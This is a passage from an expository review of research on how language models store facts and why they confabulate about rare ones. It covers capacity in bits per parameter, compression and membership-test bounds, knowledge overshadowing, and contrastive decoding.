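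The study is also observational. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in both size and training data, and nobody randomized how often each topic appeared. Smith and colleagues say that a causal test would need controlled pretraining, in which researchers vary how often a concept appears without changing the model's capacity.

### From overlap to the S-shaped curve

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula by adding power laws to their signal-and-noise account:

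1. The effective number of dimensions for storing facts, *N*, grows as some power of the parameter count *P*. The noise floor is the typical random overlap, 1/√*N*.
2. The signal of a fact, which must exceed the floor for recall, grows as some power of its frequency.
3. A few concepts are very common and most are rare. If we rank concepts by frequency, the frequency of the *k*-th is roughly proportional to 1/*k*^1.23, an exponent that the researchers estimated from 65,026 research concepts. Lowering the floor therefore brings in more concepts, and the number recalled grows as a power of *P*.
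4. Within a topic, the frequency of each fact grows as *S*^δ, with δ below 1 because new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The fraction recalled is then a power of *P* times a power of *S*, and its logarithm is a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S*.
5. A fraction can't exceed 1, so the researchers pass this sum through a logistic function.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 each assume a power law, but the data determine only the combined exponents, so the assumptions can't be checked separately. The logistic function is a convenient choice that doesn't follow from the argument. Smith and colleagues point out these assumptions and acknowledge that the data are consistent with this form but don't rule out others.

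Step 1 poses a larger problem for the interference hypothesis. The floor of 1/√*N* is the overlap of a single pair of facts, but the noise in the birthplace memory also grew with the number of facts stored. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that total interference depends on the number and strength of active competitors, but their formula includes neither, so it can't separate interference from weak learning.

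Smith and colleagues also support the interference account with results from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. When they plotted recall against total number of weights, these models followed the same trend as dense models. The researchers take this as a sign that total size sets the noise floor, but total size would also matter if a larger model simply had more room to store facts.

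### The same curve without interference

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derive a similar trade-off between model size and fact frequency without assuming any overlap between stored associations. Their theory describes an ideal learner with limited capacity, which stores whatever most improves its predictions. A rare fact improves them very little, so the learner does better to use that capacity for other text. The fact is worth storing only above some threshold frequency. The threshold falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the more useful regularities in other text and has capacity left over.

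Under the theory, the threshold should fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15 in models trained on synthetic biographies. They also found roughly a power law on PopQA for the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity.

This is hard to tell apart from the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted, in which the number of works needed to reach a given score falls as *P*^3.2. If the frequency of a single fact grows as *S*^0.4, which step 4 permits, then the frequency needed for that score falls as *P*^1.28, as Gu and colleagues predicted. The exponents don't show which theory is right, the one in which noise masks weak facts or the one in which the model never stores them.

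An explanation based on weak learning needs even fewer assumptions. Suppose each exposure strengthens a fact a little, a larger model gains more from each exposure, and recall begins when the fact's total strength passes a threshold that varies from fact to fact. Recall would then rise along an S-shaped curve as either model size or fact frequency increased, even if facts didn't affect one another.

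A single exposure has a weak effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents that appeared once in OLMo 2's training with matched held-out documents. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by 0.022 per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The effect was real, since the trained document showed the larger gain in 85% of pairs, but the model could fail to recall a fact with so faint a trace even without competition from other associations. A wrong answer also does not prove that the model has no trace of the fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that OLMo 2 internally represents many rare facts that it fails to give in its answers.

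### Training with a known number of exposures

Researchers can control frequency exactly by inventing people with random attributes, such as birthplaces and employers, and choosing how many times each person appears in training. Lu and Zhang (2026) did this in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, using 1 to 256 biographies per person and setting that number independently of the person's attributes. They trained the same model on the same data in the same order, once with 16-bit multiplication and once with a less precise 4-bit format.

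With 4-bit training, the model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. When the researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, it needed 1.52 times as many. Most of the gap remained when they tested both models at 16 bits, so rounding when answering was not the main cause. Both models had to store the same number of facts, so a difference in load can't explain the gap. The simplest explanation is that the 4-bit model learned less from each exposure.

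Lu and Zhang also built a simple theory in which exposures add up until recall begins and facts don't interact. Without being fitted to the recall data, it predicted the order of how much their different training formats and noise tests hurt recall, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They didn't measure the overlap between keys, which lower precision might also have changed. Still, their results show that learning strength can shift the whole curve of recall against frequency even when the amount of material is fixed.

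Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, has a similar effect. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on facts about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often in the data and most of whom appeared rarely. With every optimizer they tried, the models learned the facts about the frequent people almost perfectly. On the rare people, models trained with the newer Muon did substantially better than those trained with Adam, and those trained with plain gradient descent did worst. The models trained with Adam could therefore have stored many of the rare facts they failed to learn.

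Wang and colleagues model a linear associative memory whose keys are all at right angles, which rules out crosstalk. Gradient descent still learns rare facts much less well than common ones after the same training, so a gap between rare and common facts is not evidence of crosstalk on its own. To support their assumption about the keys, they show that keys in Llama 3 8B are nearly at right angles on average, though a few pairs may still be close together.

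Studies that add more material come closer to varying load. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, changed the number of invented people in the training data. Their models went through an early stage, like the one Nichani and colleagues found, in which their answers did not depend on who the question was about. The length of this stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people. That looks like an effect of load, but adding people also makes each one come up less often, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the details belong to that individual.

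The same difficulty affects an experiment in which Gu and colleagues removed people from the training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56% of the people, it answered about 40% of the questions correctly. The model had fewer facts to store, but the biographies took up the same share of the training text, so each remaining person also appeared more often.

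Gu and colleagues also found that a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. By contrast, when Lu and Zhang mixed facts about 20,000 people into web text, a model with 42 million parameters learned many of them after 10 to 100 exposures. This difference is consistent with interference, because the second model had far fewer people to learn, but each person also made up a larger share of its training text.

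In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the total amount of training text while keeping the number of exposures to specific material fixed. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, choosing the number of repetitions at random. The models trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens in total. With the same number of repetitions, the models trained on more text remembered the inserted material less well on nearly every test. The larger models needed fewer repetitions to remember it.

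This result fits interference, since more text means more facts to store. It also fits the theory of Gu and colleagues, because the inserted material made up a smaller share of the training text. Forgetting could also explain it, since the repetitions were further apart in the longer runs. When Wei and colleagues inserted material only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it. Later learning may have overwritten it. That would also be a kind of interference, but one that damages the stored fact during training rather than overriding it when the model answers.

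They also looked for interference between the three kinds of inserted text. Models that received only one kind recalled it about as well as models that received all three. This is only weak evidence against the interference hypothesis, because the insertions made up just 0.08% of the training text, so leaving some out hardly changed how much the models had to store. Book passages, biographies and test questions are also probably too different to interfere much with each other.

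None of these pretraining studies varied the overlap between keys at a fixed number of exposures. Kaplan and colleagues did, but while adding new facts to models that had already finished pretraining. A direct test could use the same invented biographies and replace some of the ordinary text with biographies of extra people, while keeping the length of training and the number of exposures to a few test people constant. In one version, the extra people would have names and careers similar to those of the test people. In another, they would have nothing in common with them. If recall of the test people fell further in the first version, weak learning from too few exposures could not explain the difference.

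## Why limited memory forces errors on facts the model has seen

A model can get a fact wrong even after training on it many times, because its weights hold a limited amount of information. Information is measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, and choosing among *K* equally likely answers takes log₂ *K* bits. A digit from 0 to 9 takes 3.32 bits, and a birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6.

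The bit budget per fact is the amount of information a model can store divided by the number of facts it has to store. Suppose the facts follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. If the budget is smaller than the facts require, the model must get some of them wrong, however it stores them.

### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much a model can store by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, along with the city where the employer was based. These details and the person's pronoun contain 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They calculated the fewest bits a trained model could be storing from how well it predicted the names and attributes, then divided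 by its number of parameters.

When each person appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, even those without MLPs. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold the attributes of about 42 million people. With 100 appearances per person, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, so a model's capacity depends on how often it sees the facts as well as on its size.

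At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Yet GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered only 19% of PopQA's questions about the least popular subjects, which have Wikipedia pages. Its training text contained much more than an encyclopaedia, but such a low score from so large a model suggests that limited capacity is not the only cause of its errors.

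Later estimates are of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much can language models memorize?* (2026). They separated what a model memorizes about its training data from the general patterns it learns, and measured capacity on data with no patterns to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2–4 bits per parameter as the range this work supports.

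In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts and searched for the narrowest model that learned every fact. When they counted every parameter, their six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the original estimate. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could learn many more. This seems to contradict the estimate, but the models also have a separate vector for each entity, and the table of these vectors grows with the data. In the largest test, the table contained 99% of the parameters.

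In that largest test, the vectors had only 19 components for 16,640 entities, so many of them had to overlap heavily. The model still got all 49,920 facts right. Overlap therefore need not cause errors if training adjusts the weights enough times. These models could see each fact up to 40,000 times, far more often than a rare fact appears in ordinary training, and learning slowed sharply as the width approached the minimum.

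### Error on seen facts and error on unseen ones

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a bound that separates two sources of error. Suppose there are *N* possible questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them, stores what it has seen in *B* bits and then has to answer a question drawn at random from all *N*. Its average error is at least

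(*M*/*N*) · δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*K*)

The second term covers questions the learner never saw. Nothing in its memory bears on their answers, so it can only guess, and it is right once in *K* times. The first term covers the questions it did see. Here δ(*r*) is the lowest error rate that any method of storage can achieve with *r* bits per fact. An error rate of *D* requires

*r* = log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

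bits per fact, where *h*(*D*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *D*. With *D* = 0, this gives the full log₂ *K* bits. With *D* = 1 − 1/*K*, the error rate of pure guessing, it gives zero.

The proof starts from the fact that a memory of *B* bits can carry at most *B* bits of information about the answers the learner saw, so the learner's replies from that memory can't carry more. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that replies with error rate *D* must carry at least *M* · *r* bits, with *r* as defined above. If *M* · *r* is more than *B*, an error rate of *D* is impossible.

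A memory of 160 bits can store 48 facts without error when each fact has 10 possible answers. The table shows what happens as a learner sees more of 5,000 questions. The last column gives calculated results for a simpler memory that stores 48 facts perfectly and guesses the rest.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all 5,000 questions | Error on seen facts if 48 are kept perfectly |
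|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89% | 4% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 28% | 89% | 47% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 88% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 86% | 88% |

As the number of facts the ideal learner has seen grows from 50 to 500, its error on those facts rises from 1% to 65%, but its error across all the questions falls slightly.

The last column is more surprising, because it shows that keeping some facts intact and dropping the others is not the best use of a full memory. With 500 facts, this kind of selective memory, which Wang and colleagues discuss, gets only about 93 right, including lucky guesses, while the best possible memory gets about 173. The best memory is like a book of 2¹⁶⁰ random answer lists, each with 500 digits. The learner finds the list that agrees with the truth in the most places and stores only that list's number. No fact has bits of its own, and which facts come out right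 depends on all the others.

This advantage requires all facts to be equally worth storing. When some come up more often than others, a good memory also favours the frequent ones, as in the associative memory of Cabannes and colleagues. The advantage also requires a code that no one could search in practice, so a trained network may fall well short of it.

The bound favors the learner in one respect because it doesn't count the memory needed to record which questions the learner has seen. Recording which 50 of the 5,000 questions it saw would take about 400 bits, more than twice the learner's total memory.

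### Injecting facts into a fixed adapter

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models by teaching them invented facts. Each fact linked a random string to a digit from 0 to 9. They froze the model's own weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added to each of several weight matrices. The adapter's rank sets its size. For Qwen3-8B, they obtained these error rates on the injected facts:

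| Injected facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Guessing would give a 90% error rate. The error rate rises with the number of facts at every adapter rank, but with a larger adapter the rise begins at a higher number of facts. Three other models with rank-16 adapters showed the same pattern, with error rates of 29–43% at 8,192 facts. The researchers report separate results on strings they had never injected for only one of these three models, and its error rate on those strings stayed close to 90% throughout, as expected from guessing.

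They also tested facts that share information. When each independent fact determined the answers to about ten questions, error on 8,192 questions was 9%, compared with 45% when every question had an independent answer. The number of independent facts therefore matters more than the number of questions. Shared information would help with facts that follow a rule, but a birthday or a dissertation title can rarely be inferred from other facts.

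In these experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained on two sentences about each fact in each of ten passes through the data, so every fact appeared about 20 times at every load. If the model learned facts independently, 20 appearances should have worked equally well for 512 facts and for 28,672. The rise in error is therefore consistent with the interference hypothesis, which predicts more errors as load increases. It is also consistent with the adapter running out of capacity, so the two explanations still need to be distinguished.

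### Why some false statements look exactly like true ones

To avoid confabulation, a model must recognise false statements as well as produce answers. This requires a membership test, which decides whether a plausible statement belongs to the set of known facts. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li calculate how much memory this test needs. They assume that true statements are scattered at random among a much larger number of plausible ones, and that the model has seen every true statement. Their result therefore doesn't depend on facts being missing from the training data, unlike the bound that Kalai and colleagues base on singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in that data.

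The Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, is a simple example. It starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, it calculates several positions from the item and changes the zeros there to ones. To test an item, it checks whether all of that item's positions hold ones. Every stored item passes, but so does any other item whose positions were all filled by stored items.

A short counting argument gives the cost of such a test. Choose a random group that contains a fraction *q* of all plausible statements. Each true statement has a chance *q* of falling in the group, so all *n* of them do so with probability *q*ⁿ. It takes about (1/*q*)ⁿ attempts to find a group that contains every true statement, and recording which attempt succeeded takes *n* log₂(1/*q*) bits. A memory that stores this number and accepts everything in the group will accept all the facts and a fraction *q* of the false statements.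 Its cost per fact is

log₂(1/*q*) bits

With 2 bits per fact, the memory accepts 25% of false statements, and with 10 bits it accepts about 0.1%. No method can do better than this when true statements are rare enough. The memory needed to reject every false statement grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

Even a 0.1% error rate can produce many errors. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a memory that used 10 bits per fact and judged each date separately would accept a wrong date for about one person in three. Storing the date directly takes only 8.5 bits, but such a memory would also produce a date for anyone it had never stored. Most of the bits are needed to distinguish the people it has stored from everyone else.

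Guo and Li's main theorem applies when the memory gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 and the penalty for error is logarithmic, as it is when language models learn to predict text. They prove that there is then a single best way to use limited memory. All true statements get the same high confidence, a fraction *q* of false statements get that confidence too, and the remaining false statements get zero. If errors on true and false statements count equally, the shared confidence is 1/(1 + *q*). With 2 bits per fact, the memory would assign 80% confidence to every true statement and to a quarter of the false ones.

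The limited memory gives some false statements the same score as facts, so no confidence threshold can separate the two. Being vaguely unsure about many statements instead would use bits on distinctions that reduce the penalty less.

A model can accept fewer false statements by also rejecting some true ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* derives a limit on this tradeoff. With 2 bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts 90% of true statements must accept about 15% of false ones, and a model that accepts half of the true statements must accept 1.6% of the false ones. The paper shows that general rules and isolated facts compete for the same memory, so a model can learn the rules well and still confabulate about facts they don't cover.

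Guo and Li tested the theorem on small transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models learned to tell them from other random strings. As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the true ones. The scores contained about 12% more information than the minimum needed for the same average penalties. The models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li.

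They repeated the test by training adapters for Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. Other runs used random 13-digit numbers. All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the bound, and the runs on real ISBNs did no better than those on random numbers. The model's earlier training made learning faster but didn't reduce the information it needed.

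These percentages show that the scores have nearly the best possible shape for the errors the models make, but they don't measure how much of the available memory the models used. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what the small transformers stored.

### A full memory and crosstalk are different things

Both bounds hold for any store, so they prove that errors must occur but not that crosstalk causes them. Crosstalk does cause the errors in a Bloom filter, where a false item passes because several stored items have together filled its positions. Another kind of filter never mixes facts, yet the same limit applies to it. It gives each fact its own slot and keeps a short code calculated from the fact, so a false item passes when its code happens to match the one in its slot.

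Crosstalk can also cause errors in a memory with plenty of room. In the earlier example of two sculptors, the fact about the famous one overrode the weakly stored fact about the other, and this would have happened even if the memory held only those two facts.

The adapter experiments look more like this second case. Storing 28,672 digits takes about 95,000 bits. Even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million trainable parameters, going by the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B. At the 0.17 bits per parameter that Guo and Li measured in a rank-4 adapter, it could hold about 500,000 bits, about five times the amount needed. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and Guo and Li trained for 80 passes instead of ten, but the adapter probably failed before it was full.

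Twenty repetitions were less effective when there were more facts. One possible cause is crosstalk when the model answers. Another is overwriting during training, which may have happened in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, because repetitions of the same fact were further apart when the dataset was larger.

Guo and Li would reply that what matters is the effective budget, the information about these facts that training actually puts into the weights. They argue that this budget is far smaller than the parameter count suggests, because training discourages pure memorization and the model learns grammar and other widely useful patterns first. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times.

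By the rule of 2 bits per parameter, that model had room for about 500 million bits, and the profiles needed only 40 million, even at 100 bits each. Four appearances were evidently too few for the model to use this capacity. An effective budget describes this outcome but doesn't explain it, because it is defined by what the model ended up storing. The explanation has to come from how learning works, and weak learning and interference are both still possible causes.

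Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on text that was seven-eighths biographies from a pool of 100 million people and one-eighth biographies of the people it was supposed to learn. Each person in the large pool appeared at most about 0.2 times on average, so the model learned almost nothing about them. Yet after 100 appearances of each person it was supposed to learn, the model stored only a twentieth as much about those people as it did without the extra biographies. When the extra biographies repeated the same 1,000 people instead, there was no loss.

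The unwanted facts can't have filled the memory, since the model hardly stored them. More repetition made up for most of the loss, as a model that saw each useful person 1,000 times stored nearly as much as one that saw each person 100 times with no extra text. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography also reduced the loss, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

Interference explains this quite well. New people keep changing the shared weights, while the 1,000 repeated people soon stop requiring changes. The special token would give the useful people more distinct keys. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the token lets the model detect which text is rich in knowledge and give it priority. A third explanation follows from the membership bound. The model had to distinguish the people it had stored from many strangers, and with the token marking the useful people, it did not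 have to store that information. One could separate these explanations by putting the same token on all the biographies and varying only how similar the strangers' names are to those of the useful people.

### Evidence for shared or selective storage

Stored facts can interfere with each other when a model answers only if they share weights. If a model instead stored some facts perfectly in separate weights and dropped the rest, its errors would be guesses about the missing facts. The bounds allow both arrangements, so working out which one a model uses requires looking at how its errors are distributed across facts it saw equally often.

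If storage is selective, a model should recall a stored fact under any reasonable wording of the question and a dropped fact under none. If storage is shared, it should recall many facts under some wordings but not others. Wang and colleagues found results closer to the second prediction in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had been further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. With 512 injected facts, the model got 4% wrong when asked directly and 15% wrong when the question was paraphrased. With 8,192 facts, the figures were 33% and 57%. Some of the gap reflects difficulty with new wordings, which was present even at the lowest load. But the gap grew from 11 to 24 percentage points as the load increased, which suggests that crowding weakened many facts without erasing them.

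A dropped fact should also leave no trace. If a model gives the wrong answer but scores the right one well above other plausible answers, or relearns the fact faster than it learns a new one, it has kept some information about the fact. Ye and colleagues found that OLMo 2 represents many rare facts it fails to state, which is evidence of this kind.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version titled *How much do language models memorize?*, report that as a dataset grows, the total a model memorizes stays constant and is divided equally between items. Equal division would be evidence for shared storage, but a constant total alone would not be enough, because the average per item falls in the same way when a model memorizes a few items fully and none of the others. Their items were passages of text, which may behave differently from facts.

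Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without publishing the details, that a model near its capacity could lose much more than a proportional share of its knowledge when they removed its last layer. Most facts must therefore have depended on several layers at once. A model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter and spreads facts this widely can hardly store each one in separate weights.

There is also good evidence that models select what to store, but this selection is between kinds of text. The ideal learner of Gu and colleagues may leave out a whole collection of rare biographies until it has spare capacity. Every fact within the collection is equally valuable, so favoring one person over another gives no advantage. A model could therefore select among sources and still mix up the facts it takes from each.

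The pretraining test proposed earlier, which keeps the test people fixed and varies the extra people, could settle this more decisively if researchers recorded which test facts each model retains. If storage is selective and depends on frequency, the models should all retain the same test facts, apart from variation between repeated runs. If storage is shared, the retained facts should change with the extra people, and the lost facts should be those whose keys are close to many others.

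## When a frequent fact replaces a rare one in the answer

Language models sometimes answer a question about a rare fact with the answer to a similarly worded but more common question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Because the wrong answer belongs to another fact, researchers can look for its source in the training data, which they couldn't do from accuracy scores alone.

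In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, a politician. Without "singer", the prompt could introduce any famous North Korean, and Kim is presumably the one texts mention most. The word "singer" rules him out but has too little effect on the answer.

More generally, the training data contains two sets of true statements that share most of their words. Each set has its own distinguishing word and answer, and one set is larger. Overshadowing occurs when a question contains the smaller set's distinguishing word but the model gives the larger set's answer.

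Zhang and colleagues call such an answer amalgamated because it joins the question from one true statement to the answer from another. If the model had picked a name at random, repeated attempts would give different names, most unconnected with North Korea. An amalgamated answer fits most of the question, and someone who knew the training data could predict it. But Kim could also be an obvious guess, like Harvard for Kalai.

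### From five questions to controlled frequencies

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B questions with two conditions and counted mentions of the competing combinations in Dolma, its public training data. OLMo's list of outstanding female AI scientists included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the dominant combination and none of the rarer one. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein. For that question, they counted 11,365 mentions of the dominant combination and 7,265 of the rarer one.

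They published only five such questions, and these two don't clearly show a frequent fact replacing a rare one. If Dolma never mentions female AI scientists, there was no rarer fact to replace. In the Einstein case, the frequent version is only 1.6 times as common as the rare one, and the error may instead come from models' known tendency to neglect "not".

The experiments with invented facts are more informative. In one task, a model learns the locations of six events, each introduced by the same question. Five took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The task tests whether the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event.

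Zhang and colleagues score this with a relative hallucination rate:

*R* = (how often the rare question gets the frequent answer) ÷ (how often the frequent questions get it)

If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the questions about Dubai events and to 45% of those about Istanbul events, *R* is 45/90, or 50%. Dividing by the first rate adjusts for models that haven't yet learned the frequent answer. A model that ignored the distinguishing words would answer "Dubai" equally often to both kinds of question and score 100%, whatever the frequencies. *R* therefore measures how much the model ignores the words that should change its answer.

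In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on four such tasks. The rate rose with the imbalance on every task. On the location task, GPT-J's rate was 29% when the frequent answer had ten times as many statements as the rare one, and 76% when it had a hundred times as many.

The design also keeps exposure to the rare fact constant while its competition grows, which most studies of frequency can't do. According to the 2025 paper's description of its dataset, each group contains one rare statement, whether it competes with two frequent ones or a hundred. Low exposure alone therefore can't explain why the model uses the distinguishing word less as the number of frequent statements grows.

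### The log-linear law

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens and varied three things:

- **Popularity (*P*)** is the number of frequent statements for each rare one. They used ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1.
- **Length (*L*)** is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. It is 7 in the singer example and ranged from 1 to 100 in the experiment.
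- **Model size (*S*)** ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

They report that *R* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the relation is

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*c)

where α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The line can't continue indefinitely, because a model can't do more than disregard the distinguishing word completely. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, Llama 2 7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1.

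Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict the results of fine-tuning on ordinary sentences. The tasks covered times, locations, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. In the arithmetic task, many versions of "8 < 11" competed with "9.8 > 9.11". On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the observed rate, which would be four percentage points for a rate of 50%.

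The agreement is close, but the fine-tuning data has the same structure as the synthetic data, with one answer that is nearly always right and one exception. The law holds for sentences as well as random tokens. It is much less clear whether it holds for ordinary training text, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to measure popularity there.

They also give single examples from widely used models. When asked who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 included Kaplan, who co-wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when a longer question described the rest of the apparatus. The second example fits the effect of length, since the longer question kept the word "dead" but added more familiar words around it.

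### Recovering the neglected word

If a model has learned something about the rare fact, the right answer may be recoverable without retraining. Zhang and colleagues try this with CoDA, short for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge. To find a token that the model has neglected, CoDA removes each token of the prompt in turn and compares the model's predictions with and without that token. It then favours the answers that the neglected token makes more likely.

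When asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. In an illustration with invented numbers, Bengio has a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.50 without it, while an African researcher has 0.10 with the word and 0.02 without it. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio. CoDA subtracts each name's log probability without the word from its log probability with it. This ranks the names by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.8 for Bengio and 5 for the African researcher, so CoDA picks the African researcher. To avoid promoting absurd answers, it considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

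The paper's summary gives gains of 27.9% on its own overshadowing dataset, 13.1% on a test called MemoTrap and 18.3% on one called NQ-Swap. These are percentage points, and each is the best single result on that test:

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
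| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

On the other MemoTrap tasks, the gains were between 5.5 and 9.2 points.

The two outside tests, MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, measure whether a model follows the text in front of it when that text conflicts with what it has memorized. Neither is about rare entities. MemoTrap includes requests to end a proverb with an unusual word, and NQ-Swap supplies a document in which its makers have replaced the true answer with another name. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, CoDA raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 56.0% to 56.3%. Overshadowing may cause few errors on ordinary trivia, or CoDA may not find the neglected word there. CoDA's success on the random tokens is more relevant to rare facts. CoDA often found the right answer among the model's own candidates, so the model had stored some of the facts that it failed to give.

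### Questions that contain several cues

Zhang and colleagues contrast shared words with a distinguishing word. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, generalise this to every combination of words in the prompt, adjacent or not. In their example, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but OLMo tends to produce other singers. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John more likely, because John composed music for that film.

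They define the association between some input words and an output as the logarithm of how many times more likely those words make the output. If a name appears in 1% of all outputs and in 8% of those where the prompt contains certain words, the association is log 8. They assume that different combinations of words act independently, so the associations add up and the model gives the answer with the larger total.

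In overshadowing, the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one, so the model should give it confidently and repeatedly. With a very rare fact, both associations may be close to zero, and the answer depends on chance. The distinction is useful because a study of rare entities will usually contain both kinds of error, and only in overshadowing does a stronger association displace the right answer.

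Sun and colleagues looked for the words responsible for an error by replacing parts of the prompt with similar tokens and finding the combination that best predicted the error. They then kept only half of the prompt, filled in the rest in four different ways and checked whether the same error returned. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it returned 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% when the best competing method chose the words. In one example, GPT-4o wrongly identified a linked paper as the famous one on the Adam optimizer, and kept doing so when unrelated words surrounded a similar link. In OLMo, how often the words triggered the error correlated at 0.72 with how often Dolma documents containing those words also contained the wrong answer.

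The theory behind this method treats the vectors for different word combinations as nearly at right angles to each other. The wrong answer is therefore produced because the question contains a cue for it, not because its key resembles the key of the right answer. This is competition between stored associations, but it would occur even in a memory whose keys did not overlap.

A misleading cue can displace even a fact that the model otherwise recalls correctly. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is *not* in Chicago. They also added a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before each of 21,919 prompts. The false answer then outranked the true one much more often, and repeating the sentence increased the effect.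 A word related to the false answer, such as "France" for "French", could also have this effect, so the models weren't only copying words from the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model that combines the words of the prompt and uses the result to query an associative memory. When the model has fewer dimensions than words, the trained word vectors overlap, especially those of words with similar meanings. This overlap could make a related word a cue for the wrong answer. They also prove that the memory can still recall almost perfectly if the prompt contains enough good cues and the overlaps meet certain conditions.

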